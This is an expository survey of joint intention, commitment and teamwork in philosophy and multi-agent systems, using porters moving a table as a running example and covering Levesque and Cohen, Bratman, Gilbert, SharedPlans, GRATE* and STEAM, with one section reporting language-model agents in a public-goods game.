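People have little trouble with High-Low. Gold and Sugden report an experiment by Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues in which 56 students played two such games for money. In one, High paid ten times as much as Low, and in the other the ratio was only 10 to 9. In each game, 54 of the 56 chose High.

This looks like good evidence for team reasoning, but simpler theories make the same prediction. A player who expects the other to choose at random should choose High even when the ratio is 10 to 9, since High is then worth 5 and Low 4.5. A player who expects the other to think like that should also choose High. To separate the theories, an experimenter needs a game in which they disagree:

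| Game | A player who expects a random choice | A team reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| **High pays 10, Low pays 9** | High (5 against 4.5) | High (10 against 9) |
| **A joint job pays each player 4, a safe job pays 3, waiting in vain pays 0** | Safe job (3 against 2) | Joint job (a total of 8 against 6) |
| **Three identical doors pay 10, one blue door pays 9, different doors pay 0** | A 10 door (2.5 against 2.25) | Blue door (9 against 3.33) |

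In the game with the doors, both players must pick the same door, but they can't tell the three identical doors worth 10 apart. A team reasoner sees that if both aim for a 10, they will match only a third of the time, so the blue door is the better plan. A player who assumes the partner picks at random prefers a 10 door, as does a player who expects to face that player, and so on. The game is a cleaner test than the prisoner's dilemma because both players always get the same amount, so it makes no difference whether they are selfish or generous.

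### How many have to obey

Anyone who designs a rule for a group faces the same uncertainty. In *Robust Normative Systems*, Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2008) describe compliance as one of the most important and most neglected issues for such rules. Agents may also break a rule by accident, for example because a message fails to arrive.

Ågotnes and colleagues study three ways to describe how much disobedience a rule can survive. One identifies the agents whose compliance is necessary or sufficient for the rule to work. Another gives the proportion of agents who must comply. The most general gives the condition as a logical formula. For the heavy table, any two of the three porters are sufficient and no particular porter is necessary. The proportion is two thirds, and the formula is

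(Ada ∧ Ben) ∨ (Ada ∧ Cleo) ∨ (Ben ∧ Cleo)

where each name means that the porter complies.

The formula is more informative when agents differ. If only Cleo has the key to the stage door, the formula becomes Cleo ∧ (Ada ∨ Ben). Two thirds of the porters are still needed, but Ada and Ben are no longer enough without Cleo.

A designer can make a rule more robust by asking more agents to act than the job requires. Suppose each porter has an 80 per cent chance of obeying, independently of the others. If the rule requires only Ada and Ben to come, the table moves 64 per cent of the time. If it requires all three to come, the table moves 90 per cent of the time. For the lift that holds eight, suppose each of twelve people has a 90 per cent chance of obeying an instruction to wait, and everyone who doesn't wait gets in. If the rule requires four people to wait, the lift is overloaded 34 per cent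 of the time. If it requires six to wait, the lift is overloaded less than 2 per cent of the time, but it usually leaves with empty places.

These sums assume that each agent obeys with a fixed probability, but agents may decide whether to obey based on what they expect the others to do. Ada's presence makes a difference only if exactly one of the other two comes. If each comes with a probability of 80 per cent, the chance of this is 32 per cent. A cleared stage is worth 10 to her, so going is worth 3.2, slightly more than the 3 she loses in effort. If the others each come with a probability of 90 per cent, the chance falls to 18 per cent and going is worth only 1.8. She should then stay at home if she cares only about the stage and her own effort. When a rule calls on more members than the task needs, the group can therefore still succeed if someone is accidentally absent, but each member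 may be tempted to leave the work to the rest.

The hall can reduce this temptation by telling only Ada and Ben to come and keeping Cleo in reserve. If only one of them arrives, that porter phones Cleo. If each porter still responds 80 per cent of the time, the table moves just as often as when all three are told to come. Cleo is needed only 32 per cent of the time, and when she is called, she knows that moving the table depends on whether she comes.

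Agents can also disobey for different reasons. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which agents weigh reasons for and against obeying. The system penalises disobedience but records some of it as a sign that the rule may need reform. It excludes trolls from this process. If a porter stays at home because he expects to lift alone, his absence may also be a sign that the rule is badly designed.

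### Language models that agreed to look after themselves

Agents may understand each other well and still decide not to contribute. In *CollabSim*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested language-model agents in several games that psychologists and computer scientists had designed for people. In one game, DayTrader, groups of three, six or nine agents invested money over 30 rounds. A private investment doubled, and the investor kept all of it. Money in a group pool tripled, and all the agents shared it equally, whether or not they had contributed. The agents could talk after every five rounds.

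In a group of three, an agent that puts $1 in the pool gets $1 back, because the dollar is tripled and split equally among the three. Investing it privately would return $2. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The agent earns more by investing privately whatever the others do, even if it is sure they will contribute, but all three would earn more if everyone contributed than if everyone invested privately. In a group of nine, an agent gets back only 33 cents per dollar contributed. From the second round on, the highest earner in each round also received a $90 bonus, which gave the agents another reason to invest privately.

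All the agents had an ordinary description of a character to play, and some also received advice based on research into human collaboration. The advice was to check that they understood each other, agree on their goals and communicate as genuine partners. The table gives the percentage of investments that went to the group pool, first without the advice and then with it.

| | 3 agents | 6 agents | 9 agents |
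|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 4** | 61 / 83 | 64 / 15 | 0 / 13 |
| **Qwen3.6** | 0 / 57 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| **GPT-5.5** | 4 / 4 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| **Claude 4.6 Sonnet** | 0 / 83 | 1 / 84 | 1 / 64 |

Without advice, only Llama 4 made much use of the pool. In one failed run, an agent noted that the others had confirmed they were also investing privately, because doubling their money was "too reliable to risk on the group pot". The agents had communicated well enough to know what to expect of each other. After every action, Chen and colleagues also asked the agents how they saw the situation and what the others were trying to do. In DayTrader, their answers became more alike as the groups grew, apparently because more agents recognised the same reason not to contribute.

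The agents were also following instructions to maximise their own money and behave like participants pursuing personal profit, so their choices are poor evidence that these models are selfish by default. Their choices do show that agents can reach a shared understanding without adopting a shared goal.

With the advice, Claude agents in groups of nine finished with an average of $15,005, compared with $3,252 without it. Bacharach would predict this if the advice led them to see the game as a problem for "us", but the advice changed several things at once, so the cause is uncertain. It hardly affected GPT-5.5, and it made Llama 4 less cooperative in groups of six. Chen and colleagues don't report how much these rates vary between repeated runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

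They also conclude that cooperation falls when agents can send fewer messages, but their results for groups of three are mixed. Llama 4's cooperation rate without advice fell from 61 per cent to zero, but two of the other models were already at zero, and Qwen3.6's rate with advice rose from 57 to 83 per cent.

A rule could change the agents' incentives directly by fining private investment. Leaving the bonus aside, the pool would become the better choice for each agent in a group of three if the fine were more than $1 for every dollar invested privately, or more than $1.67 in a group of nine. As with the porters' fines, whoever enforces the rule would need to see what each agent did.

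## What agents commit to when they form a joint intention

Suppose Ada and Ben overcome these doubts and agree to move the table at half past five. Each intends to do their part, and they mutually believe this. This may seem enough for a joint intention.

### Why matching intentions do not make a convoy

*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) uses an example with two cars to show that a joint intention requires more than matching individual intentions and mutual belief about them. Suppose Ben doesn't know the way home from the hall, so Ada drives ahead and he follows until he knows the way. Each intends to do this for as long as the other does, and they mutually believe that they both have this intention.

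On the way, Ada may realise she doesn't know where Ben lives. She then has to give up her intention to lead him there, and nothing in the arrangement stops her from speeding off and leaving him puzzled. Or Ben may recognise a street, decide the trip has served its purpose, and pull over to enjoy the view without considering what Ada will think.

The arrangement can fail even if neither of these things happens, because each driver knows that they could. If Ada makes an odd turn, Ben may wrongly conclude that she can no longer lead him and make other plans. If Ben stops because of engine trouble, Ada may conclude that he knows the way and drive on. Even if she would stop for him, he may not realise it and may keep driving a failing car for fear of losing her.

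The example is aimed at two earlier accounts, one by Tuomela and Miller and one by the computer scientists Barbara Grosz and Candace Sidner. Both build joint intention from individual intentions and mutual belief. In a real convoy, Ben would signal once he knew the way, and until then Ada would assume he was still following. Levesque and colleagues wanted a definition of joint commitment that implies this behaviour, so that the drivers don't have to agree on it separately.

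### From one agent's goal to a joint goal

They start with a single agent, x. It has a persistent goal p, held for a reason q, if it believes that p is false, wants p to become true, and will go on wanting this until it believes that p is true, that p can never be true, or that q no longer holds. In symbols,

PGoal(x, p, q) = Bel(x, ¬p) ∧ Goal(x, ◇p) ∧ [ Goal(x, ◇p) U (Bel(x, p) ∨ Bel(x, □¬p) ∨ Bel(x, ¬q)) ]

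where Bel stands for belief and the other symbols have the same meanings as before, except that this "until", U, doesn't imply that the end ever comes. Levesque and colleagues call an agent without the q clause fanatically committed. An intention is a persistent goal to have done something while believing throughout that one was doing it. If Ada means to switch on the stage lights and then leans on the switch by accident, the lights come on but she hasn't carried out her intention.

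The obvious way to extend this to two agents is to treat them as one agent, with mutual belief in place of belief and a mutual goal in place of the goal. Ada and Ben would then have a joint goal of moving the table if they mutually believed that both wanted it moved, and if this stayed true until they mutually believed that the table had been moved, that it could never be moved, or that the reason for moving it no longer held.

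This version fails when only one of them learns that the goal is impossible. Suppose they agree at noon, and at four Ada finds that the table is bolted to the floor and can't be moved. She can't keep aiming at something she believes impossible, so the mutual goal ends at four. But by the definition, it had to last until they mutually believed that the table couldn't be moved, and Ben doesn't know about the bolts. Therefore they never had a joint goal, even at noon.

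Letting the goal lapse whenever mutual belief in it lapses would not help, because any doubt about the other person would then dissolve the agreement, as in the convoy. Levesque and colleagues instead weaken what each member may expect of the other. Ada has a weak goal of moving the table if one of these is true of her:

| What Ada believes | What she wants |
|---|---|
| **She doesn't think the table has moved, and thinks it still could** | To get it moved |
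| **The table has moved** | For her and Ben to believe this mutually |
| **The table can never be moved** | For her and Ben to believe this mutually |

Two agents have a joint persistent goal if they mutually believe that p is false, mutually believe that both want it to become true, and will continue to mutually believe that both have at least the weak goal until the commitment ends. With MBel for mutual belief between them,

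JPG(x, y, p, q) = MBel(¬p) ∧ MBel(both have the goal ◇p) ∧ [ MBel(both have the weak goal p) U (MBel(p) ∨ MBel(□¬p) ∨ MBel(¬q)) ]

Agents jointly intend an action when they have a joint persistent goal of having done it together while mutually believing throughout that they were doing it. Wooldridge and Jennings require this mutual belief only immediately before the action starts.

### What each member is committed to

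If x and y are the same agent, the joint persistent goal reduces to an ordinary persistent goal. If they are different, each has the persistent goal individually. If Ada later believes neither that the table has been moved nor that it can't be, then she and Ben can't mutually believe either, so the commitment is still in force and she must have the weak goal. Only the first row of the weak-goal table fits her, so she must still want to get the table moved.

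She therefore can't give up just because she suspects that Ben has. But if she learns about the bolts, she replaces her goal of moving the table with a new persistent goal of making it mutually believed that the table can't be moved. The same holds if she learns that someone has already moved it. In the convoy, Ben can't just drive home once he knows the way, because he is still committed to letting Ada know. (These results assume that agents don't change their minds about what is impossible.)

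The joint persistent goal ends when Ada finds the bolts, because she no longer wants to move the table. The weak goals continue, and they bind the pair until Ben knows too. Levesque and colleagues use this to explain why contracts usually specify something to deliver. A party to a contract has to show the other that the work is done, so it would be strange to pay someone just to think.

Ada is committed to the whole result rather than to lifting end A whatever happens. If Ben can't lift his end, she may refuse to lift hers. If he loses his grip, she should be willing to put her end down and start again. She also won't deliberately do anything that makes his part impossible.

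An agent that keeps working when its partner may already have given up may waste effort. Levesque and colleagues reply that the agent can count on its partner to tell it if that happens, and that a team whose members quit at the first doubt would achieve little. In *Teamwork*, Cohen and Levesque (1991) describe this as a bargain: an agent accepts the overhead of a joint activity and in return can share the work in a way that survives certain failures and misunderstandings.

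An awkward consequence of the definition is that Ada has to convince Ben that the table can't be moved, not just tell him. If he thinks the bolts will come out, they don't mutually believe that it can't be moved, and she must keep trying to persuade him. Levesque and colleagues restrict their theory to cases in which the members eventually agree, though they suggest that the reason q could include a clause about disagreements that nobody can resolve.

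The definition also can't describe a broken commitment. If Ada goes home at five because she is bored, she no longer has even the weak goal. The definition requires that goal to last, so it implies that she and Ben never had a joint persistent goal, but Ben would say that they had one and that she broke it.

Finally, suppose the concert is cancelled, so there is no longer any reason to clear the stage, and Ada hears about it first. She would have to go on wanting to move the table until she and Ben mutually believed that the reason had gone, but the definition of a weak goal doesn't give her the goal of telling him.

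### Separating the commitment from the rules for ending it

Wooldridge and Jennings fill this last gap. They also object that Levesque and colleagues build one set of exit rules into the meaning of commitment. Wooldridge and Jennings instead treat a commitment as a pledge and the convention as a separate list of rules for monitoring that pledge. Each rule pairs a condition with a goal. If a member comes to believe that the condition holds, the member must adopt the goal and keep it until the commitment ends.

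The minimal convention has three rules, one for each case in which a member believes the group's goal has been achieved, is impossible, or has lost its motivation. In each case, the member must aim to make this belief mutual within the group. The commitment ends as soon as any one of these beliefs becomes mutual.

A designer who wants different terms can leave the definition of commitment alone and change the list. Suppose the hall wants to provide for porters who change their minds. It could add either of these rules:

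| If a porter believes that… | …the porter must aim for this | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| **They no longer want to take part** | Everyone in the group mutually believes this | They may leave once the others know |
| **They no longer want to take part** | Everyone in the group mutually believes that all have agreed to stop | They need the others' consent |

The first rule might suit porters who can easily find a replacement, and the second might suit a team holding a piano on a staircase. Under either rule, the commitment ends for everyone, so if Ada leaves a group of three, Ben and Cleo must make a new commitment to carry on as a pair.

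The formal definition needs some repair before a designer can use it this freely. Suppose the hall adds a rule that a porter who is running late must tell the others. Under the definition, reaching any rule's goal ends the commitment, so Ada would dissolve the team by texting Ben that she was ten minutes late. The definition should distinguish goals that end the commitment from goals that members must pursue along the way.

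It also requires every member to keep the original goal until the commitment ends. After finding the bolts, Ada would still have the goal of moving the table until Ben knew about them too. In the logic of Levesque and colleagues, an agent's goals must be consistent with its beliefs, so this would bring back the flaw in their first version. Wooldridge and Jennings describe goals as what an agent would ideally like to bring about, which may allow goals it believes impossible, but a weak goal would be a cleaner solution.

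### If Ada simply changes her mind

Philosophers disagree about whether a joint intention gives its members any claim on one another. Suppose that at five o'clock Ada decides she would rather go home. The table can still be moved, Ben still wants to move it, and they made no special arrangement about leaving.

Bratman's account is the most permissive of those that say how members' intentions must be related. Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, gives five conditions that together are sufficient for a shared intention, though perhaps not necessary. Applied to the porters, they are:

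1. Ada and Ben each intend that the two of them move the table.
2. Each intends that they do so partly because of the other's intention.
3. Each intends that their detailed plans fit together and that they respond to one another as they go.
4. Other things being equal, each will keep the intention if, and only if, the other does.
5. All this is largely out in the open.

The first condition is too weak by itself. In *Joint Action*, Butterfill imagines two strangers who happen to be blocking the aisle of a plane. Each sees that the other isn't about to move and intends that "we" block the aisle, but they don't seem to be doing it together. The second condition also rules out the case of a man who intends that he and a companion go to New York together, but plans to do this by forcing the companion into the boot of his car.

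The fourth condition answers an objection by the philosopher David Velleman, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a person can intend only what is up to them to settle. Whether Ben lifts the table is up to Ben, not Ada. Bratman replies that if Ada can count on Ben to keep his intention as long as she keeps hers, she can be confident that they will move the table if she intends it. Ben might keep his intention because he needs her help, because the job is no fun alone, or because they exchanged promises.

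If Ada drops her intention for no good reason, she may be open to criticism as irrational, because plans are useful only if they are fairly stable. But on Bratman's account she doesn't thereby wrong Ben. She may owe him a warning, or even her help, if she promised it or led him to rely on her, but that obligation comes from morality and isn't part of the shared intention itself. Bratman imagines a string quartet whose members have been reading Ayn Rand and insist that they have no obligations to each other, but who could still play beautifully together.

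This works well while everyone's intentions last. Ada's intention that they move the table gives her a reason to help Ben with his end. If she drops the intention, she loses that reason, along with any reason it gave her to warn him. In the theory of Levesque and colleagues, by contrast, a member keeps the weak goal after privately finding that the task is done or impossible. Bratman's fourth condition also seems to cause a problem in the convoy, because if Ben wrongly thinks that Ada has given up, he should give up too. The fifth condition makes such mistakes less likely, but it doesn't specify what the drivers should do when they make one.

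Searle's account, in which each participant has a special we-intention, is even less informative about leaving. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, someone could have such an intention while hallucinating, and Searle doesn't explain how different people's we-intentions must fit together. Ada could think "we are pushing the car" when Ben is only leaning on it to stretch, or when nobody is there. Searle's account therefore can't settle what Ada owes Ben if she loses her we-intention.

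### Needing the others' consent

*Shared intention and personal intentions* (Gilbert, 2009) gives the strictest answer. In one example, Queenie and Rom are walking to the next town to shop. Halfway there, Queenie stops and says she isn't going any further. Rom is likely to think that she can't just decide that, and if asked why not, he need only say that they are on their way to the shops. He would have reacted differently if she had asked whether he minded.

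Gilbert argues that a shared intention can't consist only of personal intentions, because people can drop their own intentions whenever they like but can't drop a shared one without the other parties' agreement. On her account, a shared intention is a joint commitment to intend something "as a body", which means that the parties are to act, as far as possible, like a single agent with that intention. They create the commitment by openly expressing their readiness for it, and these expressions must be common knowledge among them. No party can cancel it alone unless they have an understanding that allows this. Each party owes it to the others to do their part, and the others have the standing to demand it and to rebuke anyone who fails.

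So Ada needs Ben's consent to go home. She may still be justified in leaving without it, for example because her child is ill, but her commitment would remain in force. Gilbert (2022), in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, adds that someone who can't continue can usually just say so. People can also agree on looser terms. If Patty runs into Fred on Fifth Avenue and they walk together for as long as it suits them both, either may stop at any time.

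On Gilbert's account, a joint commitment can exist even if nobody means to honour it. In one of her examples, Marta and José agree to walk to the bank, but Marta secretly plans to start a quarrel halfway there, and José plans to complain about his knee. Gilbert holds that getting to the bank is still their collective goal. Bratman, in *Two Faces of Our Idea of Acting Together* (2022), replies that their intentions would explain why the walk breaks down, but not any coordination. He accepts that their agreement may create obligations, but he thinks it is a mistake to infer a shared intention from those obligations.

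Bratman's account is the right one for an agent that has to predict what its partner will do. If Ben and Ada have a joint commitment to move the table and both secretly intend to break it, each has grounds for complaint, but the table will stay where it is. Gilbert's account is more useful afterwards, when Ben wants to know whether he is entitled to be angry. Unlike the definition of Levesque and colleagues, it can describe a broken commitment.

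The Stanford Encyclopedia reports two further objections to Gilbert's account. First, some philosophers find its ban on leaving unilaterally too strong. Abe Roth, for example, suggests that each participant might have the authority to revise a shared intention when circumstances change, and that the others should accept the revision unless they think it is a mistake. Second, expressing readiness to each other already seems to be something people do together, so the account may assume what it is meant to explain.

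Tuomela's later work combines elements of Searle and Gilbert. Like Searle, he holds that individuals have we-intentions that don't reduce to ordinary intentions. But in his view, as Grosz and Hunsberger summarise it in *The Dynamics of Intention in Collaborative Activity*, a full joint intention rests on an agreement that obliges the participants to adopt the relevant intentions. If Ada goes home, she breaks that agreement. Whether she could have withdrawn by giving notice presumably depends on its terms.

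Computer scientists who build collaborative programs reached a similarly strict rule for practical reasons. *Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) develops SharedPlans, a model of what agents must believe and intend to have a plan together. The model has three main requirements. Members must mutually believe in a way of doing the task, even if that method is incomplete. Each must intend that the group do the whole task and that the others succeed in their parts. Individuals or subgroups must also have their own plans for each part.

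In their main example, Kate and Dan cook dinner. Kate makes the appetiser, Dan makes lasagne, and they make the dessert together. Kate may have decided on mushroom puffs but not yet chosen a recipe. She doesn't have to know how Dan makes his lasagne, but because she intends that he succeed, she shouldn't use the only suitable pan when he needs it. Both must know how they will make the dessert. They could also pay someone else to make it.

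Plans like this are incomplete at first, so the members have to fill in the details while keeping their intentions consistent with each other. If Kate decides that dinner will be at Martha's house and Dan decides that it will be at Larry's, each still intends that they have dinner, but their intentions no longer match. Grosz and Hunsberger therefore add a rule that members may change their intentions about the group's activity only in accordance with a group decision. Dan can still decide by himself to change how he makes his lasagne, because that task is his alone.

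If giving up the activity counts as such a change, Ada can't abandon the plan without a group decision. This is close to Gilbert's rule, but it lets the group choose how to decide. If all the porters had agreed to settle such matters by majority vote, Ada and Cleo could end the plan against Ben's wishes.

| Account | What Ada may do if she changes her mind |
|---|---|
| **Levesque and colleagues** | She can't leave for that reason alone, unless the reason q covers it |
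| **Wooldridge and Jennings** | Whatever the group's convention allows |
| **Bratman** | She may leave, but a promise or Ben's reliance on her may create a moral duty to tell him or to stay |
| **Searle** | The account has no rule |
| **Gilbert** | She needs Ben's consent, unless they had a different understanding |
| **Tuomela** | She breaks the agreement, unless its terms let her leave |
| **SharedPlans with Grosz and Hunsberger's rule** | She needs a group decision |

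None of these accounts makes telling Ben enough to end the commitment in every case. A designer who wants that rule has to write it into the convention or the reason q. If Ada and Ben commit themselves for as long as both want to, the commitment ends once they mutually believe that she no longer wants to. If Ada wants to leave because of a better offer or a conflicting duty, she has more to weigh than a change of mood.

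### When messages may be lost

Levesque and colleagues use mutual belief both to start a commitment and to end it. As Ada and Ben's texts showed, agents can't be certain of reaching mutual belief when their messages may get lost. Computer scientists call a version of this difficulty the coordinated attack problem, in which two generals will win only if they attack at the same time.

Suppose an exchange of messages were the shortest that could guarantee that Ada and Ben act together. The sender of the last message can't tell whether it arrives, so must act either way. The recipient must then also act either way, or the sender might act alone. They therefore didn't need the last message, which contradicts the assumption that the exchange was the shortest. So no exchange can give the guarantee.

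If mutual belief required this kind of certainty, two porters with only an unreliable phone connection could never form a joint persistent goal. If they had formed one face to face, they might never be able to end it, and Ada would keep sending confirmations of confirmations forever after finding the bolts.

Levesque and colleagues assume that agents can always reach the right mutual belief. One better reply is that beliefs don't have to be certain, or even true. If Ada and Ben each take it for granted that texts arrive, and that the other does too, a text can produce mutual belief. However, if Ada's text gets lost, she will wrongly think they share a belief.

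Agents also don't always need messages to reach mutual belief. If Ada and Ben are standing by the table when they find the bolts, each sees the bolts and sees the other looking at them. Levesque and colleagues mention an expiry date as another way to do without messages. Suppose the porters agree in person that their commitment lasts until six. If both have reliable watches and know it, then at six they can mutually believe, without communicating, that the commitment is over.

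A designer can also require less than mutual belief. Wooldridge and Jennings's conventions can contain any goal, so a rule could require only that Ada get one confirmation from Ben. Bratman's fifth condition requires only that the participants' intentions be largely out in the open, and doesn't mention endless levels of belief.

Often very little communication is enough. In the piano job, each porter gets 4 if both come, 3 for stacking chairs instead, and nothing for waiting in vain. Suppose Ada texts Ben that she will be at the piano at half past five, and that 90 per cent of texts arrive. If Ben comes whenever he gets the text, going is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 to Ada, more than the 3 she would get from stacking chairs. If Ben gets the text, he knows she will be there, so he should come too. They succeed nine times out of ten with a single message, although Ada never learns whether it arrived.

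Agents need more certainty when a mistake would be worse. For example, two people who might be crushed by a piano should wait until they can see each other. But the proof only rules out a complete guarantee, which few joint actions need.

### Groups that a rule puts together

So far Ada and Ben have chosen to work together, but the house rule makes them part of a group whether or not they choose to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example of how someone can belong to a group without sharing its aim. During the space race, a graduate student might do government-funded rocket research while caring only about a career and a mortgage, and not about their country's effort to beat the Soviet Union.

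In the theory of Levesque and colleagues, it doesn't matter why the porters have a goal, so long as they have it and mutually believe that they do. The reason q could be that the rule is in force. If Ada and Ben each adopt the goal of moving the table because of the rule, and they mutually believe this, they can have a joint persistent goal without having chosen each other. But if Ada suspects that Ben means to ignore the rule, they have no joint persistent goal, even if he is in fact willing.

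In Wooldridge and Jennings's model, a rule can motivate a joint commitment, but each agent still has to choose to adopt the goal. SharedPlans likewise require each member to hold certain intentions. A group usually starts such a plan by deciding to, though Grosz and Hunsberger allow that it may begin without an explicit decision.

Bratman developed his account for a narrower range of cases. *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention* (Bratman, 2008) sets aside groups in which some members have authority over others, so it covers two people walking together but not a school trip led by a teacher. According to Smith (2014), Bratman's later book also sets aside groups within legal institutions and groups whose members come and go. A team of porters under a head porter falls outside these limits, but the porters could still meet the five conditions. Bratman allows people to share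 an intention for different reasons, and because moving the table takes two people, each porter has reason to keep the intention only while the other does. But if each plans only to turn up to avoid a fine, neither intends that they move the table, so they don't share an intention.

Tuomela's later account is more demanding about motives. Roth explains in *Proprietary Reasons and Joint Action* that a full participant acts for the group's reason, for example because it is their duty as a member. Someone who does the same work only out of self-interest merely functions as if they were a member. Tuomela admits that people often act for both kinds of reason. If a hall relies on fines, its porters may therefore move the table while hardly acting together in his sense. The rule isn't enough for joint action on Searle's account either, because each porter still needs a we-intention.

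Gilbert's account is the easiest for people who had little choice to satisfy. She holds that even someone who agrees to a game of tennis because the other player threatens to blow up their house is party to a joint commitment, though they may be justified in breaking it. People can also become jointly committed without explicit agreement, as when Isobel tells Jake and Kirsten to go to London together, and they exchange pleased glances and start planning the trip.

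Gilbert also allows for authority, where people may openly express their readiness to be committed by someone else's decisions within certain limits. If the porters have all made clear that they will follow the head porter's instructions about furniture, he can jointly commit them to moving the table without asking each time. A new porter who has never expressed such readiness isn't yet a party to the commitment, even though the house rule applies to them from their first day.

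The porters' commitment to each other is also separate from what they owe the hall. If Ben agrees that Ada may go home, she no longer owes him her help, but he can't release her from the house rule. If the hall later abolished the rule, Ada and Ben would still be committed to each other, unless they had made the rule a condition of their commitment.

Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2022), in *Towards a Mechanistically Neutral Account of Acting Jointly*, offer a way to describe such groups without settling what their members intend. They argue that after four decades philosophers still disagree about which mental states make an action joint, and they propose to start from the goals of the actions. Several actions have a collective goal if, taken together, they are directed to a single outcome. Something must coordinate the actions in a way that would normally help bring the outcome about, which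 could be an intention, a habit or the structure of a situation.

On this view, a rota that sends one porter to each end of the table could give their lifting a collective goal, even if both porters were thinking only about their pay. Such a rota may be all the hall needs on an ordinary evening. But it gives Ben no reason to phone Ada if he finds the table bolted down, so if she wants to count on him to call, she should ask him to.

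## Carrying out the joint plan and keeping partners informed

A definition can oblige Ben to phone Ada about the bolts, but a program also needs a procedure for detecting such problems and acting on them. Before he worked with Wooldridge on the four-stage model, Jennings built GRATE, a general framework for programs that cooperate in industry. In *Coordination Through Joint Intentions in Industrial Multi-Agent Systems*, he describes how it broke down whenever something unexpected happened. Some programs kept pursuing a goal that another program had already detected was obsolete. Others dropped a request for something more important without telling the requester. Still others waited for results from a partner that had abandoned the task.

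### Three programs and a power cut

*Joint Intentions as a Model of Multi-Agent Cooperation in Complex Dynamic Environments* (Jennings, 1992) describes GRATE*, an extension of GRATE that Jennings tested in a simulation based on an electricity network in northern Spain. Three programs look for faults. The monitoring program reads messages from the network to detect whether anything is wrong. The diagnosis program identifies the failed components, first roughly and then in detail. The blackout program identifies which part of the network is out of service, and the diagnosis program uses this result to check its own.

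Whichever program notices the need for joint work becomes the organiser, and the team then forms in four steps:

1. The organiser asks every program that it thinks could contribute, and each replies yes or no.
2. It chooses the smallest group that can do the job and proposes a time for each action in turn.
3. Each program compares the proposed time with its existing commitments. It accepts if it is free or if the new task matters more than the old one, which it then moves. Otherwise it suggests a later time, and the organiser adjusts the rest of the plan.
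4. The organiser announces the final plan.

For example, the blackout program has a priority-6 task planned from time 19 to 29 and a priority-3 task from 38 to 44. The organiser asks it to work on the blackout from 20 to 35, with priority 7. It accepts and moves the first task to 36–46, so it then has to move the second to 47–53.

Members commit to the plan as well as the goal. Besides the usual reasons for dropping a joint persistent goal, Jennings gives reasons for dropping only the plan: the result of a step is already available, the plan won't lead to the goal, nobody can do one of the steps, or someone hasn't done their step as agreed. The team then usually looks for another plan. If Ada finds the ramp blocked, she and Ben can still use the stairs. A member that drops either the goal or just the plan must suspend its own part, look for a remedy, and tell the others what has happened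 and what it proposes.

Jennings compared these "responsible" teams with two alternatives. "Selfish" programs formed teams the same way, but a program that found a problem stopped work without telling the others. "Implicit" groups had no joint plan, and their members only passed on data they thought others would want.

If the alarm is false, the monitoring program detects this at the end of its cycle, which lasts seven time units. In a responsible team, its partners stop one unit later, when its message arrives. In a selfish team, the diagnosis program completes its search for a nonexistent fault, and the whole job takes 68 units. The implicit group does as well as the responsible team here, because its members share information that is useful to the others, including changes in the network. But if the diagnosis program in an implicit group finds that it has too little data, it has no result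 to share, so the monitoring program keeps working needlessly.

Jennings and Mamdani (1999), in *Using joint responsibility to coordinate collaborative problem solving in dynamic environments*, report that responsible teams wasted significantly less effort on average than either alternative. However, they counted as waste only work done on the task after it had become pointless, not the time spent planning and sending messages. Jennings found that responsible teams started work at time 19 and implicit groups at time 7. When each message took 15 units to arrive, responsible teams started at time 131 and implicit groups still started at 7. He attributes the delay to the way GRATE* builds every plan from scratch, not to the commitment itself. Porters who clear the same stage every night could skip most of the planning and still promise to phone each other.

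### Finding someone to fill a role

Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* lists several similar failures by software pilots of simulated helicopters during military exercises in 1995 and 1996. In one, a scout crashed into a hillside and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report. In another, the commander broke off a fight and flew home without its company. The programmers first added a special plan for each failure, but new failures kept appearing. In 1997 Tambe published an alternative called STEAM, a set of 283 general teamwork rules based on joint intentions, with some ideas borrowed from SharedPlans.

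When a STEAM team needs to commit to a task, the leader broadcasts it and each member replies in turn that it is committed. The leader repeats the message if the replies don't come in time, and the team starts once everyone has confirmed. From then on, a member can end the task only by updating the team's mutual beliefs, so the commander can't leave without telling the others why.

STEAM also records how the members' roles combine. Suppose Ada and Ben are to carry the table while Cleo or Elena holds the door. The task succeeds only if

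Ada carries ∧ Ben carries ∧ (Cleo holds the door ∨ Elena holds the door)

If Cleo doesn't come, the others can go ahead as long as Elena does. If Ben doesn't come, the team must replace him with someone who can carry and whose current role isn't equally essential. This rules out Ada, who is needed at the other end, but Cleo can step in if Elena stays at the door. Cleo announces the change and gives up her old role. If nobody can replace Ben, the team agrees that it has failed and stops. Under these rules, a helicopter company that lost its only scout would fly home instead of waiting forever.

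A joint persistent goal requires Ada to keep wanting the table moved when Ben fails to appear, but it gives her no method for replacing him. STEAM provides one, but it has no way to settle disagreements and relies on the leader's choice instead.

### When a message is worth its cost

Agents that announced the start and end of every joint task would send many messages. Tambe points out that the theory of joint intentions requires members to aim at mutual belief but doesn't require them to send messages, so Ada needn't tell Ben what he can see for himself.

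Let τ be the probability that the others don't already know a fact, C_mt the cost to the team if they act without knowing it, and C_c the cost of a message. If ending the task in step is worth B, the expected value of staying silent is B − τC_mt. Sending a message that is sure to arrive is worth B − C_c. So an agent should send it if

τ × C_mt > C_c

STEAM used only the values low, medium and high, but numbers make the rule easier to follow. Suppose a message costs Ada 1.

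| Situation | τ | C_mt | τ × C_mt | Should Ada tell Ben? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **She finds the bolts while Ben is at home** | 0.9 | 10 | 9 | Yes |
| **She finds the bolts while Ben is beside her** | 0.05 | 10 | 0.5 | No |
| **The table is slipping, and Ben can probably feel it too** | 0.05 | 100 | 5 | Yes |

For the same reason, Tambe's pilots didn't report passing a waypoint when visibility was good, but they did report enemy tanks, even though the others had probably seen them.

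Ada may also be unsure whether the bolts really make the job impossible. Let δ be the probability that they do, and C_n the nuisance of calling off a job that could have gone ahead. She should call it off if

δ × τ × C_mt > C_c + (1 − δ) × C_n

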